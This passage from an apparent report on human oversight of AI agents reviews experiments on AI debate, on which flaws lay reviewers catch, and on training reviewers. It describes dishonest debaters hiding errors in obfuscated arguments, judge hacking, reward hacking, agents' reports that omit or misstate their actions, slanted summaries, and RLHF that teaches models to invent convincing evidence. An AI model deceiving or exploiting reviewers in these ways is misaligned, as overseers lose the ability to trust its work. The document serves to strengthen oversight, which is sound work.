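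The case for debate also depends on whether it still works as AI systems become more persuasive. When skilled people replaced GPT-4 in Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges, whose accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters and fell with more persuasive consultants. If this pattern continues, debate will become more useful as models improve, while advice from a single model will become more dangerous.

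Few organisations could expect their own lay reviewers to score this high. Michael and colleagues' 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of a university debating team and six of the researchers. Khan and colleagues selected 21 of 30 trained judges, who had weeks of practice before the final test. These judges did no better when they could question the debaters, so an organisation could perhaps use written debates and save its reviewers some time.

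Consultancy is also easy to beat because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, and most current models are wrong far less often. In Khan and colleagues' study, a model that could read the stories answered similar questions correctly 92.5% of the time. Someone who accepted its answers would have scored higher than the human judges of the debates did. Beating consultancy therefore does not show that debate beats deferring to a good model. Debate can still be useful, because it is meant for cases where nobody can assume that the model is honest.

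### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in Michael and colleagues' study began with almost no opinion about the fictional stories. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views. From 650 people on Prolific, they selected 34 who shared the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. These judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued over three rounds and could cite reference sources.

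Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference between the methods was clear only among judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell to 56% after consultancy and rose to 71% after debate. Sceptics improved with both methods, to 64% after consultancy and 69% after debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the published results, the judges were also poor at resisting a single mistaken consultant. They rejected the consultant's answer in about 37% of the cases where it was wrong and 16% of those where it was right. Recchia and colleagues' crowdworkers did about as well when they questioned GPT-3.5.

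Judges' confidence was more realistic after debate than after consultancy, but only slightly better than if they had said "50%" every time. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while always saying "50%" would score 0.25.

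### A test on unfamiliar science

In these experiments, the debaters had a text or reference sources to draw on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that when the debaters have no extra information, debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly. It calls for experiments with people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) report such an experiment, with 507 people recruited through Prolific, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

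The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as quantum computers and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. It had no text hidden from the judges, so its advantage over them lay in its knowledge and its skill at arguing. Participants agreed not to look anything up.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people had developed supersonic aircraft or that they had not. About half the participants chose the false one. They then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. After reading three rounds of debate, with at most 100 words per turn, they answered the narrower question again. Each participant judged one debate.

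| Who decided | Right before | Right after | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, with a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 80 people |
| One person, with a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 92 people |
| Majority of three, with a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | 72 groups |
| Three votes weighted by confidence, with a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | 72 groups |

Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs. Among the 92 people who judged alone, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one after debate, and only four went the other way. With a consultant, 16 people changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence nonetheless rose more with a consultant (from 57% to 73%) than with debate (from 58% to 68%).

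The final accuracy is much less encouraging than the improvement. After the debate, 53 of 92 people (57.6%) were right, and the 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67% includes the 50% expected from guessing. The gain looks large partly because the group started so far below 50%. People who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong. Those who began with the true belief improved from 62% to 70%. Neither group's gain was statistically reliable by itself.

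Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which again was not reliably better than guessing.

An accuracy of 58% on questions with two answers makes for weak supervision. Suppose a reviewer uses debates to check 100 claims by an agent, of which 20 are false, and is right 58% of the time on true and false claims alike. The reviewer will reject about 12 of the false claims, only two more than by tossing a coin, and accept the other eight. The reviewer will also reject about 34 of the true claims, so nearly three-quarters of the rejected claims will be true.

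### Votes, discussion and confidence

Combining several judgments improved the final accuracy somewhat. For the votes in the table, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three after the experiment and counted the answers they had given on their own, before any discussion. In the weighted version, a confident answer counted for more than a hesitant one.

The rise from 43.1% to 62.5% overstates the effect of voting. Individual judges in the three experiments that supplied the votes were right 54% to 63% of the time after the debate, so voting added at most a few points and required three times as many people. A gain of about this size is expected from simple probability, since the majority of three independent judges who are each right 58% of the time will be right about 62% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in only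 two more of the 72 groups, so it may not be an improvement.

Voting also magnifies a shared mistake. After the debate, the majority was right 83% of the time in groups where most members had started with the true general belief, but only 42% of the time where most had started with the false one. Adding more people with the same false belief would probably not help, because a majority vote is more accurate than its individual members only if they are right more often than not.

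Discussion did not detectably improve accuracy. In one condition, two to four people discussed the debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another condition, each person talked with two AI systems, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance. An organisation that wants several opinions can therefore collect them separately, without holding a meeting.

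An organisation could use judges' stated confidence to decide which verdicts to accept. In Carro and colleagues' study, 61.3% of the pooled judgments by people who had read a debate were right. Among judgments made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right, but these were only 27.6% of the total. Someone else would have to review the other 72.4%, and one in four of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong. Khan and colleagues' judges did far better. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those were right. They had more practice than Carro and colleagues' participants and had genuine quotations to rely on.

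### Arguments too tangled to follow

A dishonest debater may be able to hide an error instead of defending it. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no solution to the problem.

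For example, a dishonest debater might support a false conclusion with 50 plausible claims, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which claim to attack. If it challenges a claim at random, the judge will probably find that claim sound and side with the dishonest debater. Repeatedly dividing the argument in half doesn't help, because the honest debater cannot say which half contains the error.

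One reply is to require the debaters to write out their whole case in a form a person could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that this solves the problem but gives up the main advantage of a short debate. An AI system that wrote a program, for example, would have to document how and why every part of it worked, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

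Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules. One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither system can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. A dishonest prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding an error so well that nobody can find it.

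The new rules will also reject some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion requires 50 independent claims to be true. If the estimator gives each one a 98% chance, the chance that all of them hold is only about 36%, so a small doubt about each claim is enough to defeat the whole argument. The method therefore requires what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in these probabilities. A program with many overlapping tests might meet this condition, because no single test has to be conclusive.

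They prove that, under their assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. They corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Because the result is a mathematical proof, it cannot show how well people would judge such debates.

### Mistakes that a debater can exploit

The proofs also assume a better judge than any real person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal studies of debate treat the human's judgments as correct by definition. The paper instead allows for a person who makes mistakes when applying a check. Its guarantees depend on how often the person does so and how often the check itself would pass a false claim. An organisation would have to measure both rates for its own reviewers and tasks.

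Systematic mistakes by judges are more serious than random ones, which favour each side about equally and partly cancel out when several people vote. If judges regularly prefer the more confident debater, for example, an AI system rewarded for winning can learn to sound confident when it is wrong. Carro and colleagues call this judge hacking and cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues in which it lets a dishonest debater win. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

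Michael and colleagues' study suggests some weaknesses in human judges that a debater might exploit. Their judges reached the wrong verdict in 24 debates between human debaters. In nine, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater. In seven, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge already had. In six, the judge ended the debate after one round, before the debaters could reply to the opening statements. In 11, the fault lay at least partly with the honest debater, who failed to present important evidence when it was needed. A debate could have more than one of these problems.

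Some of these mistakes have simple remedies. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring judges to wait at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind, so that the other side can respond. This would not stop a debater from exploiting a judge's false intuition. A better-informed judge might not be misled, but debate is meant for judges who lack the relevant knowledge.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest mixed juries, whose members have different weaknesses, so that a trick that works on one person may fail on the others. Carro and colleagues found some support for this in tests with AI judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64% when the panels combined different models and assigned backgrounds. When all seven judges were copies of the same model, accuracy went from 51% to 48% after discussion. The evidence from people is weaker, because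 adding two different AI systems to a person's discussion brought no reliable gain. Carro and colleagues did not test votes by deliberately mixed groups of people, which would be the most direct test of the proposal.

Training through debate could also make AI systems less inclined to exploit mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite work by Kenton and colleagues in which this training reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure) compared with a standard training method. The evidence on training is therefore mixed, and it does not show how a person would fare against a debater trained to persuade people.

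### Debates about an agent's run

None of these experiments tested whether lay judges can use a debate to decide if an agent misbehaved during a long run. The judges answered questions about stories, COVID-19 and scientific developments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their task was structurally simple and did not involve long, multi-step work. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues suggest holding a separate debate for each action an AI system takes, but a modern coding agent could require a great many debates.

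Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a debate about an agent's code might work. One AI system submits a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function gives the wrong result. The first defends the function by going through it step by step. The second disputes what one step does, and the first cites the manual for the software library used in that step. The second replies that the manual is for a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check which version is installed and doesn't need to read the whole program.

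An agent's trace could take the place of the hidden story. Two debaters could read the whole trace and quote the parts that matter, and software could confirm that each quotation is genuine. A debater can't quote a test that never ran, but it can say the test is missing and challenge the other debater to quote its result. This might help reviewers notice omissions.

Reviewing an agent would still be harder than judging a debate about a story. Any literate person can understand a sentence from a short story, but most people would have to rely on the debaters to explain a quotation such as "HUSKY=0". Even an accurate quotation from the agent's record can be false, as when Magentic-UI recorded three items in a shopping cart that contained only two. The experiments also gave judges two answers, exactly one of which was right, whereas an agent's run may contain several faults or none.

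The last difference could produce many false alarms, because one debater would have to accuse the agent of misbehaviour in every run, including the good ones. If lay judges matched Khan and colleagues' 88% accuracy on good and bad runs alike, and 2% of runs were bad, about 87% of the runs they flagged would be good.

Researchers could test whether debate is worth this trouble by giving lay judges a mix of good runs and runs with planted faults, in realistic proportions. Some judges would read a debate about each run, and others would read a note from a single AI critic that quoted the most suspicious step. If the second group caught as many faults with no more false alarms, the critic would be the better choice because judges would have much less to read.

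## Which flaws lay reviewers catch and which need a specialist

In these experiments, how well people reviewed an AI system's work depended heavily on the kind of flaw. An organisation can therefore sort the flaws it expects by what a reviewer would need to prove each one exists, and then decide who should look for them.

A reviewer can identify some flaws from a single action, and others by noticing that two parts of the record conflict or that something is missing. If the record itself is wrong, the reviewer has to check the files or website that the agent changed. Other flaws require knowledge of the subject, a comparison of many runs, or a judgement about whether true facts together give a misleading impression.

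*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a misleading impression created in a simulated online shop. A customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps allergens. The shop's AI assistant had information showing that two models had one, and that the cheaper of them cost $302. It recommended a $268 model with an unspecified filter as "the cheapest option that may meet your requirement". The word "may" keeps the statement from being false, but the customer would probably buy the wrong machine.

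| Class of flaw | Do lay reviewers catch it? | Evidence | What would make it visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm visible in one action | Usually, if it looks alarming | In scalex.dev's game, players missed 11.7% of openly destructive commands but blocked a harmless deletion 45% of the time | A plain statement of what will change and whether the user can undo it |
| Contradiction within the record | Often | 69% of Park and colleagues' readers reported a planted one | The conflicting passages side by side |
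| Omission or unstated assumption | Half the time or less | 39% of Park and colleagues' readers reported a planted omission; three of six users in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed an estimated price | A list of required steps and of anything the agent skipped or guessed |
| False report of success that only the resulting files or website can refute | Probably not from the record alone (thin evidence) | One user in the same study believed a log that listed an item missing from the shopping cart | The file or web page itself |
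| Error needing subject knowledge | Seldom without help | In the *Confirmation bias* study, freelancers who researched each question for about 20 minutes were no more accurate than GPT-4 | A specialist's verdict, or a rule written by one |
| True facts slanted to mislead | Unreliably (thin evidence) | People barely agreed on which answers were misleading in a study by Liang and colleagues | All the facts, with a neutral summary for comparison |
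| Pattern visible only across many runs | Not from single runs (thin evidence) | Without feedback, people kept believing an assistant that was always wrong, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* | Results from many runs, checked against known answers |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the classes precisely. A flaw's class also depends on what the reviewer sees. When a coding agent deletes a failing test, the deletion is a single visible action in the trace but an omission in the final report. Changing the display can therefore make a hard flaw easier to catch.

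### Actions, omissions and false reports

Reviewers can catch a harmful action only if they understand it and have time to see it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command instead of the command's effect on the user's files. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants who watched an agent use the web missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a cart, and could not accurately recall afterwards what the agent had done. A lasting list of completed actions and a pause before any action that costs money would help with this.

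Omissions are a bigger problem in agents' reports than the experiments with planted flaws might suggest. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared reports with the action logs from the SWE-chat sessions. The average report mentioned about one action in eleven. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

Most of these omissions are harmless, since a reviewer doesn't need to know every file an agent opened. But reports left out just as much in sessions that later needed human correction as in the others, so a reviewer can't treat a brief report as a warning sign. Checking the report against the agent's original plan isn't enough either, because the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. The report and the plan may therefore agree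 even when the log shows that the agent did something else.

Checking a report against the log is hard to automate. In the same study, a small language model checked whether the log supported each claim in a report, and a researcher then judged 99 of the claims by hand. The researcher found 63 unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those. This automatic checker was too lenient, but the sample was not typical, so it does not show how often agents make false claims. Even a perfect comparison would miss an error in the log itself, so some reports of success can be tested only against the finished file or website.

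### Slanted facts

Reviewers who look for missing facts may not notice a slanted summary. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave language models 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. The models summarised each scenario twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as a bank that wanted customers to invest. The summaries for institutions seldom left out more of the unfavourable facts than the neutral summaries did, but they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and describe the facts in more flattering language, for instance by calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

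A reviewer who checked off the six facts would usually have found nothing wrong. The researchers could measure the slant because they had a neutral summary of the same facts for comparison. They did not test whether people notice the slant or make worse decisions because of it, but other studies suggest that true statements can mislead. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o still increased belief in conspiracy theories when restricted to true claims, so fact-checkers would have had no false statement to flag.

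Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people on Prolific to look for four kinds of empty or misleading language in AI assistants' answers. Ten people judged each answer for each kind. For true but misleading statements, their agreement was 0.11 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Participants saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer, and they might have agreed more if they had also seen the information the assistant withheld.

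### Patterns across many runs

Some misconduct looks like an ordinary mistake until a reviewer sees it repeatedly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether people notice such a pattern. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation later trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%.

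Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. People who could not recognise individual errors could not notice a pattern in them. Four conversations are also very few, and a real agent might misbehave in only one run out of a hundred. Giving a lay reviewer more runs is therefore unlikely to help on its own. Someone has to check the outcomes first and then count the failures by type of task, user or instruction. A lay reviewer could probably read the resulting chart.

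Finding an unknown pattern is more like research. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Developers had trained the model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. No comparable exercise exists for lay reviewers, so this work should go to specialists for now.

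### How far specialists outperform other skilled people

GPQA, a set of 448 science questions from 2023, is a well-known measure of the gap between specialists and non-specialists. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Specialists who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65%. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%.

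Assuming everyone guessed when they did not know, the non-specialists knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. The full GPQA set gives a fairer comparison than GPQA Diamond, its hardest part, because Diamond contains only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. That selection guarantees a wide gap. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out, and later models have improved substantially. GPQA is now mainly useful for showing how little people can achieve with half an hour of searching.

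In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants without specialist knowledge saw a model's answers to multiple-choice questions and then gave their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions, so their changes made the results slightly worse. Reviewing an answer may still be easier than producing one, because a reviewer only has to sense that something is wrong, but these results don't show that.

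But the model was right on about half of all the questions, so the answers participants changed were wrong more often than average. If each change counted as a flag, participants would have flagged roughly 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. This signal is weak, but it means a lay reviewer's doubts can be worth passing to a specialist even when the reviewer's own answer is not good enough to use.

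### What specialists miss

*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, has no results from lay reviewers, but it shows that even people who know the subject can struggle to find errors. In one test, a single clinician judged 222 AI-written answers, 160 of them flawed, to medical questions that the researchers had chosen to trip up AI models. The clinician's F1 score, which combines the share of approved answers that were right with the share of right answers that were approved, was 0.55 out of 1. Approving every answer would have scored 0.44.

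The clinician named the actual error in only 34% of the flawed answers. The best AI model scored 0.94 and named the error in 80%. A single specialist can be a poor safeguard against an AI system's errors on difficult questions, and another AI system may find more of them.

Three clinicians did much better on surgery. Their majority verdict on individual sentences had an F1 score of 0.94, and they correctly explained the error in 85% of the flawed sentences. Voting and judging one sentence at a time may each account for some of this success. Comparing the F1 scores directly is also misleading, because most of the surgery sentences were correct and approving all of them would have scored 0.87.

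Errors in an argument are especially hard to identify when its conclusion is right. Recchia and colleagues gave programmers written arguments about whether a program worked. The programmers identified an argument's problem 60% of the time when it reached the wrong verdict, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Experts often disagreed about those problems, so some may have been open to interpretation.

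The expert notes in *FindTheFlaws* also show that to find a marked error unaided, a reviewer must know both which of many plausible statements to doubt and what the correct fact is. A specialist can tell reviewers what to doubt in advance by listing the steps where errors are likely or dangerous. A lay reviewer can then check those steps if the correct facts are easy to look up.

### Why agreement is not correctness

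Organisations often judge reviewers by how well they agree with one another, because agreement is easy to measure without knowing the right answers. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared crowdworkers with an AI judge in this way. Both scored how well chatbots supported their users' control over their own decisions. For example, a chatbot lost points if it gave the answer to a student who had asked for guidance without the answer.

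In the study, 468 people recruited through Prolific rated 900 responses, and each response received about five ratings. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.32 between one worker and the average of the others, compared with 0.58 between the AI judge and the average of all workers. The comparison slightly favours the AI judge, because an average that includes every worker is a little steadier than one that leaves a worker out. Even so, the AI judge predicted the group's average rating much better than a typical worker did.

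That does not make the AI judge right, because crowdworkers, as Sturgeon and colleagues warn, are not a source of ground truth on this subject. When the researchers examined disagreements between the workers and the AI judge, they usually sided with the judge, possibly because the workers had too little time or knowledge. If so, closer agreement with the workers could have made the judge worse.

People can also agree because they make the same mistake, as the votes on debates showed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students with programming experience judged whether AI-written programs worked. Their ratings correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the programs were correct.

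Reviewers can also agree because they were all shown the same verdict. Liang and colleagues showed another 300 people their AI judge's verdicts and reasons. For true but misleading statements, 92% of responses agreed with the verdict, although people judging alone had barely agreed with each other. The reasons may have helped these 300 people see the problem, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have anchored on the verdict.

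A majority verdict can also depend on whose answers count. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing people who gave inconsistent ratings changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Low agreement is a good reason to look for unclear instructions or missing information. The organisation still needs to test reviewers on flaws it already knows about, even when agreement is high.

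### Training that makes errors more convincing

Flaws that reviewers miss can become more common if developers train AI systems on reviewers' approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. If people rate some wrong answers highly because the answers sound convincing, the training can reward convincing errors.

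Wen and colleagues tested this with questions about stories and with programming problems. For the stories, they hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The readers had three minutes to check each answer and its supporting argument against the story. Ten technical students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The researchers trained one version of the story model using ratings of similar arguments and another using general chatbot preferences. For programs, they simulated approval by rewarding code that passed the two simplest tests.

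| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Before training, the story model sometimes defended one answer at first and the other by the end, which evaluators easily noticed. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs sometimes passed every test the students wrote. Training can therefore remove the contradictions that lay reviewers catch best without fixing the underlying errors.

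Later work weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported serious problems. The training program cut each story so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The model that predicted approval was not given the story, so it could not check an argument against it. These problems left the model being trained with almost no way to earn a higher rating except learning to sound convincing.

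When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. The original results still show that time-limited evaluators approve more errors when a model has learned to sound right, but they are poor evidence of how often well-run training produces such a model.

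Chandna and colleagues accept that the danger is real. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, a small model claimed that a product had an unconfirmed feature in 20.9% of cases before it was trained for user satisfaction and in 84.5% afterwards. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. An organisation that uses its reviewers' approvals for training should therefore have specialists check a sample of the approved work, and give them more time than the original reviewers had.

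### Three worked assignments

An agent tidying a company's shared drive might ask to delete a folder. If the request shows only a command, a lay reviewer may block a harmless deletion or approve a disastrous one. The request should read something like "Permanently delete the folder 'Invoices 2025', which contains 214 files and has no backup". A lay reviewer who knows what the user asked for can then decide. If the folder contains a program's settings, the request should go to a technician, because a lay reviewer can't tell from the folder's name what depends on it.

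After the run, software can list the deletions for the reviewer. The list will probably be short, since only 0.3% of actions in the SWE-chat sessions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. That is about one action for every five sessions. Pattern matching would miss a command hidden inside a script, so software should also compare the files before and after the run. If the agent reports that it kept the signed contracts, the reviewer should open the folder and check that they are there.

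Suppose an agent prepares a patient's medication schedule and lists 50 milligrams of a drug. If the prescription is for 5 milligrams, a lay reviewer can find the error by comparing the two documents. If the prescription is also for 50, the lay reviewer cannot tell whether that is too much for a patient with weak kidneys. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving oversight to people with the expertise to evaluate the output, which here means a pharmacist or doctor.

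The form should keep the two checks separate, so that nobody mistakes "matches the prescription" for "safe for this patient". Because a single clinician missed so many errors in *FindTheFlaws*, a second clinician should independently check high-risk drugs. A pharmacist could also list the maximum dose for each level of kidney function. Software or a lay reviewer could then catch any dose above the limit, but a dose below it could still be wrong.

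Suppose an agent compares three suppliers and writes a summary that favours one of them. Every statement is true, but the summary opens with that supplier's low price and describes its history of late deliveries as "occasional scheduling differences". A lay reviewer should see the underlying facts and choose a supplier before reading the summary. If the summary changes the reviewer's mind, they should mark the sentence responsible and compare it with the original fact. Asking a separate model for a neutral summary could help, although that summary may have its own slant.

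Mitchell and colleagues also advise against letting people oversee an output if they benefit from its approval, so the reviewer should not be a manager whose bonus depends on cutting costs. A specialist is needed only when judging a fact's importance takes technical knowledge, such as whether a missing safety certificate rules out a supplier. Nobody has tested this procedure with lay reviewers, and they may still disagree about how much slant is too much.

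## Training, testing and supporting reviewers

An organisation has to prepare its lay reviewers once it has decided which flaws they should look for. It can give them written rules, let them practise on known cases, test them and then mix planted cases into their real work. Planted cases and practice with feedback both improved people's results in experiments, although the tasks were much simpler than reviewing an agent's run.

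### Written rules and practice

Reviewers need a written standard because their own idea of misbehaviour may differ from the organisation's. For example, many people would not expect Transluce's strict rule about switching off checks. No experiment seems to have measured whether written rules help people catch more faults, but people can fail to apply rules even when they have them in front of them.

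In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. A tutorial explained which figures counted as valid, and the rules appeared again at the bottom of every screen. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a typing error, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules. An organisation should therefore illustrate each rule with a clear violation and a harmless action that looks similar, then check that reviewers can tell the two apart.

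Reviewers can learn by practising on cases with known answers. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged which of two texts an AI system had written. Those told the right answer after each pair scored 65.1%, compared with 55.4% for those who were not. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they relied on a mistaken rule and never found out. Nobody who received feedback was consistently wrong.

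Bowman and colleagues' participants, however, hardly improved with feedback, possibly because each of their exam questions depended on different facts, while AI-written texts share features that people can learn to recognise. If so, training should concentrate on faults that recur, such as an agent treating its own estimate as an established fact. The evidence on feedback is limited. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified only ten studies that gave feedback during the main task, and nearly all of them involved classification or prediction, such as screening X-rays of baggage.

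Reviewers may also improve with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third, when the same pool of people had more experience. Some weaker raters may have dropped out between waves, so practice might not explain the whole gain.

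A sensible exercise in reviewing agents would have trainees point to the faulty step before they see the answer. It should also include good runs, so people learn not to reject a harmless command because it looks alarming.

### A qualifying test

No published experiment appears to show that a qualifying test improves detection among lay reviewers. A test may still be worth having because people's abilities differ widely. It should contain the kinds of flaws reviewers will see at work, since someone who spots a wrong digit may not notice a broken rule.

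Employers could also choose reviewers less directly, by their attitudes to AI. In the emissions study, 1,230 participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. But a questionnaire would be a poor substitute for a test, because applicants could guess which answers the employer wanted.

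Short tests are unreliable. Suppose applicants review ten bad runs and must catch seven to pass. Someone who catches 60% of bad runs on average would pass about 38% of the time, while someone who catches 80% would fail about 12% of the time.

Even 50 bad runs give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's hit rate. If the reviewer catches 33 of them, the estimate is 66%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 52% to 78%. With 200 bad runs and the same hit rate, the interval would narrow to about 59% to 72%. To reliably detect an improvement from 60% to 70%, an organisation would need about 350 independent judgements of bad runs before training and another 350 afterwards. It would also need good runs to measure the false alarm rate.

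Bad runs turn up slowly in real work. If 2% of runs are bad, a reviewer would have to see about 2,500 runs to encounter 50 bad ones, and someone else would have to identify all 50. Planting bad runs is much quicker. If ten reviewers each received five planted runs a week, the team would have 50 results after one week, and each reviewer would have 50 after ten weeks.

### Planted cases during real work

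Planted cases can also make reviewers better at finding real faults. People tend to miss things that rarely occur, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on students who looked for a letter among similar shapes on a screen.

In one of the four experiments, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each appearing in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed 50 trials that always contained a target into 150 ordinary ones, the hit rate on the ordinary trials rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Becker and colleagues conclude that the planted targets made people expect targets more often and look first at shapes that resembled the targets.

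Planting targets only helped people find the kind of target that was planted. In another experiment, where every planted target was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other target letter. A reviewer who often sees planted file deletions might therefore become more alert to deletions but still be just as likely to miss an invented test result. An organisation should plant every kind of misbehaviour it cares about and add new kinds as they appear in real runs.

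The students improved even when nobody told them which targets they had missed, but feedback seemed to help them find the letter that was planted less often. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback for this reason. They also cite other remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including a delay before people could answer. Requiring reviewers to pause before approval may therefore do little by itself.

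Airports already use planted cases. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a system that projects pictures of weapons or bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. The system gives screeners regular feedback and lets their employer measure their performance. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard may have to retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not.

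Spotting a letter or the outline of a gun is very different from reading an agent's trace, so the size of these gains may not carry over. Planting cases could also add considerable work. In the letter experiment, a quarter of the trials in the relevant block were planted.

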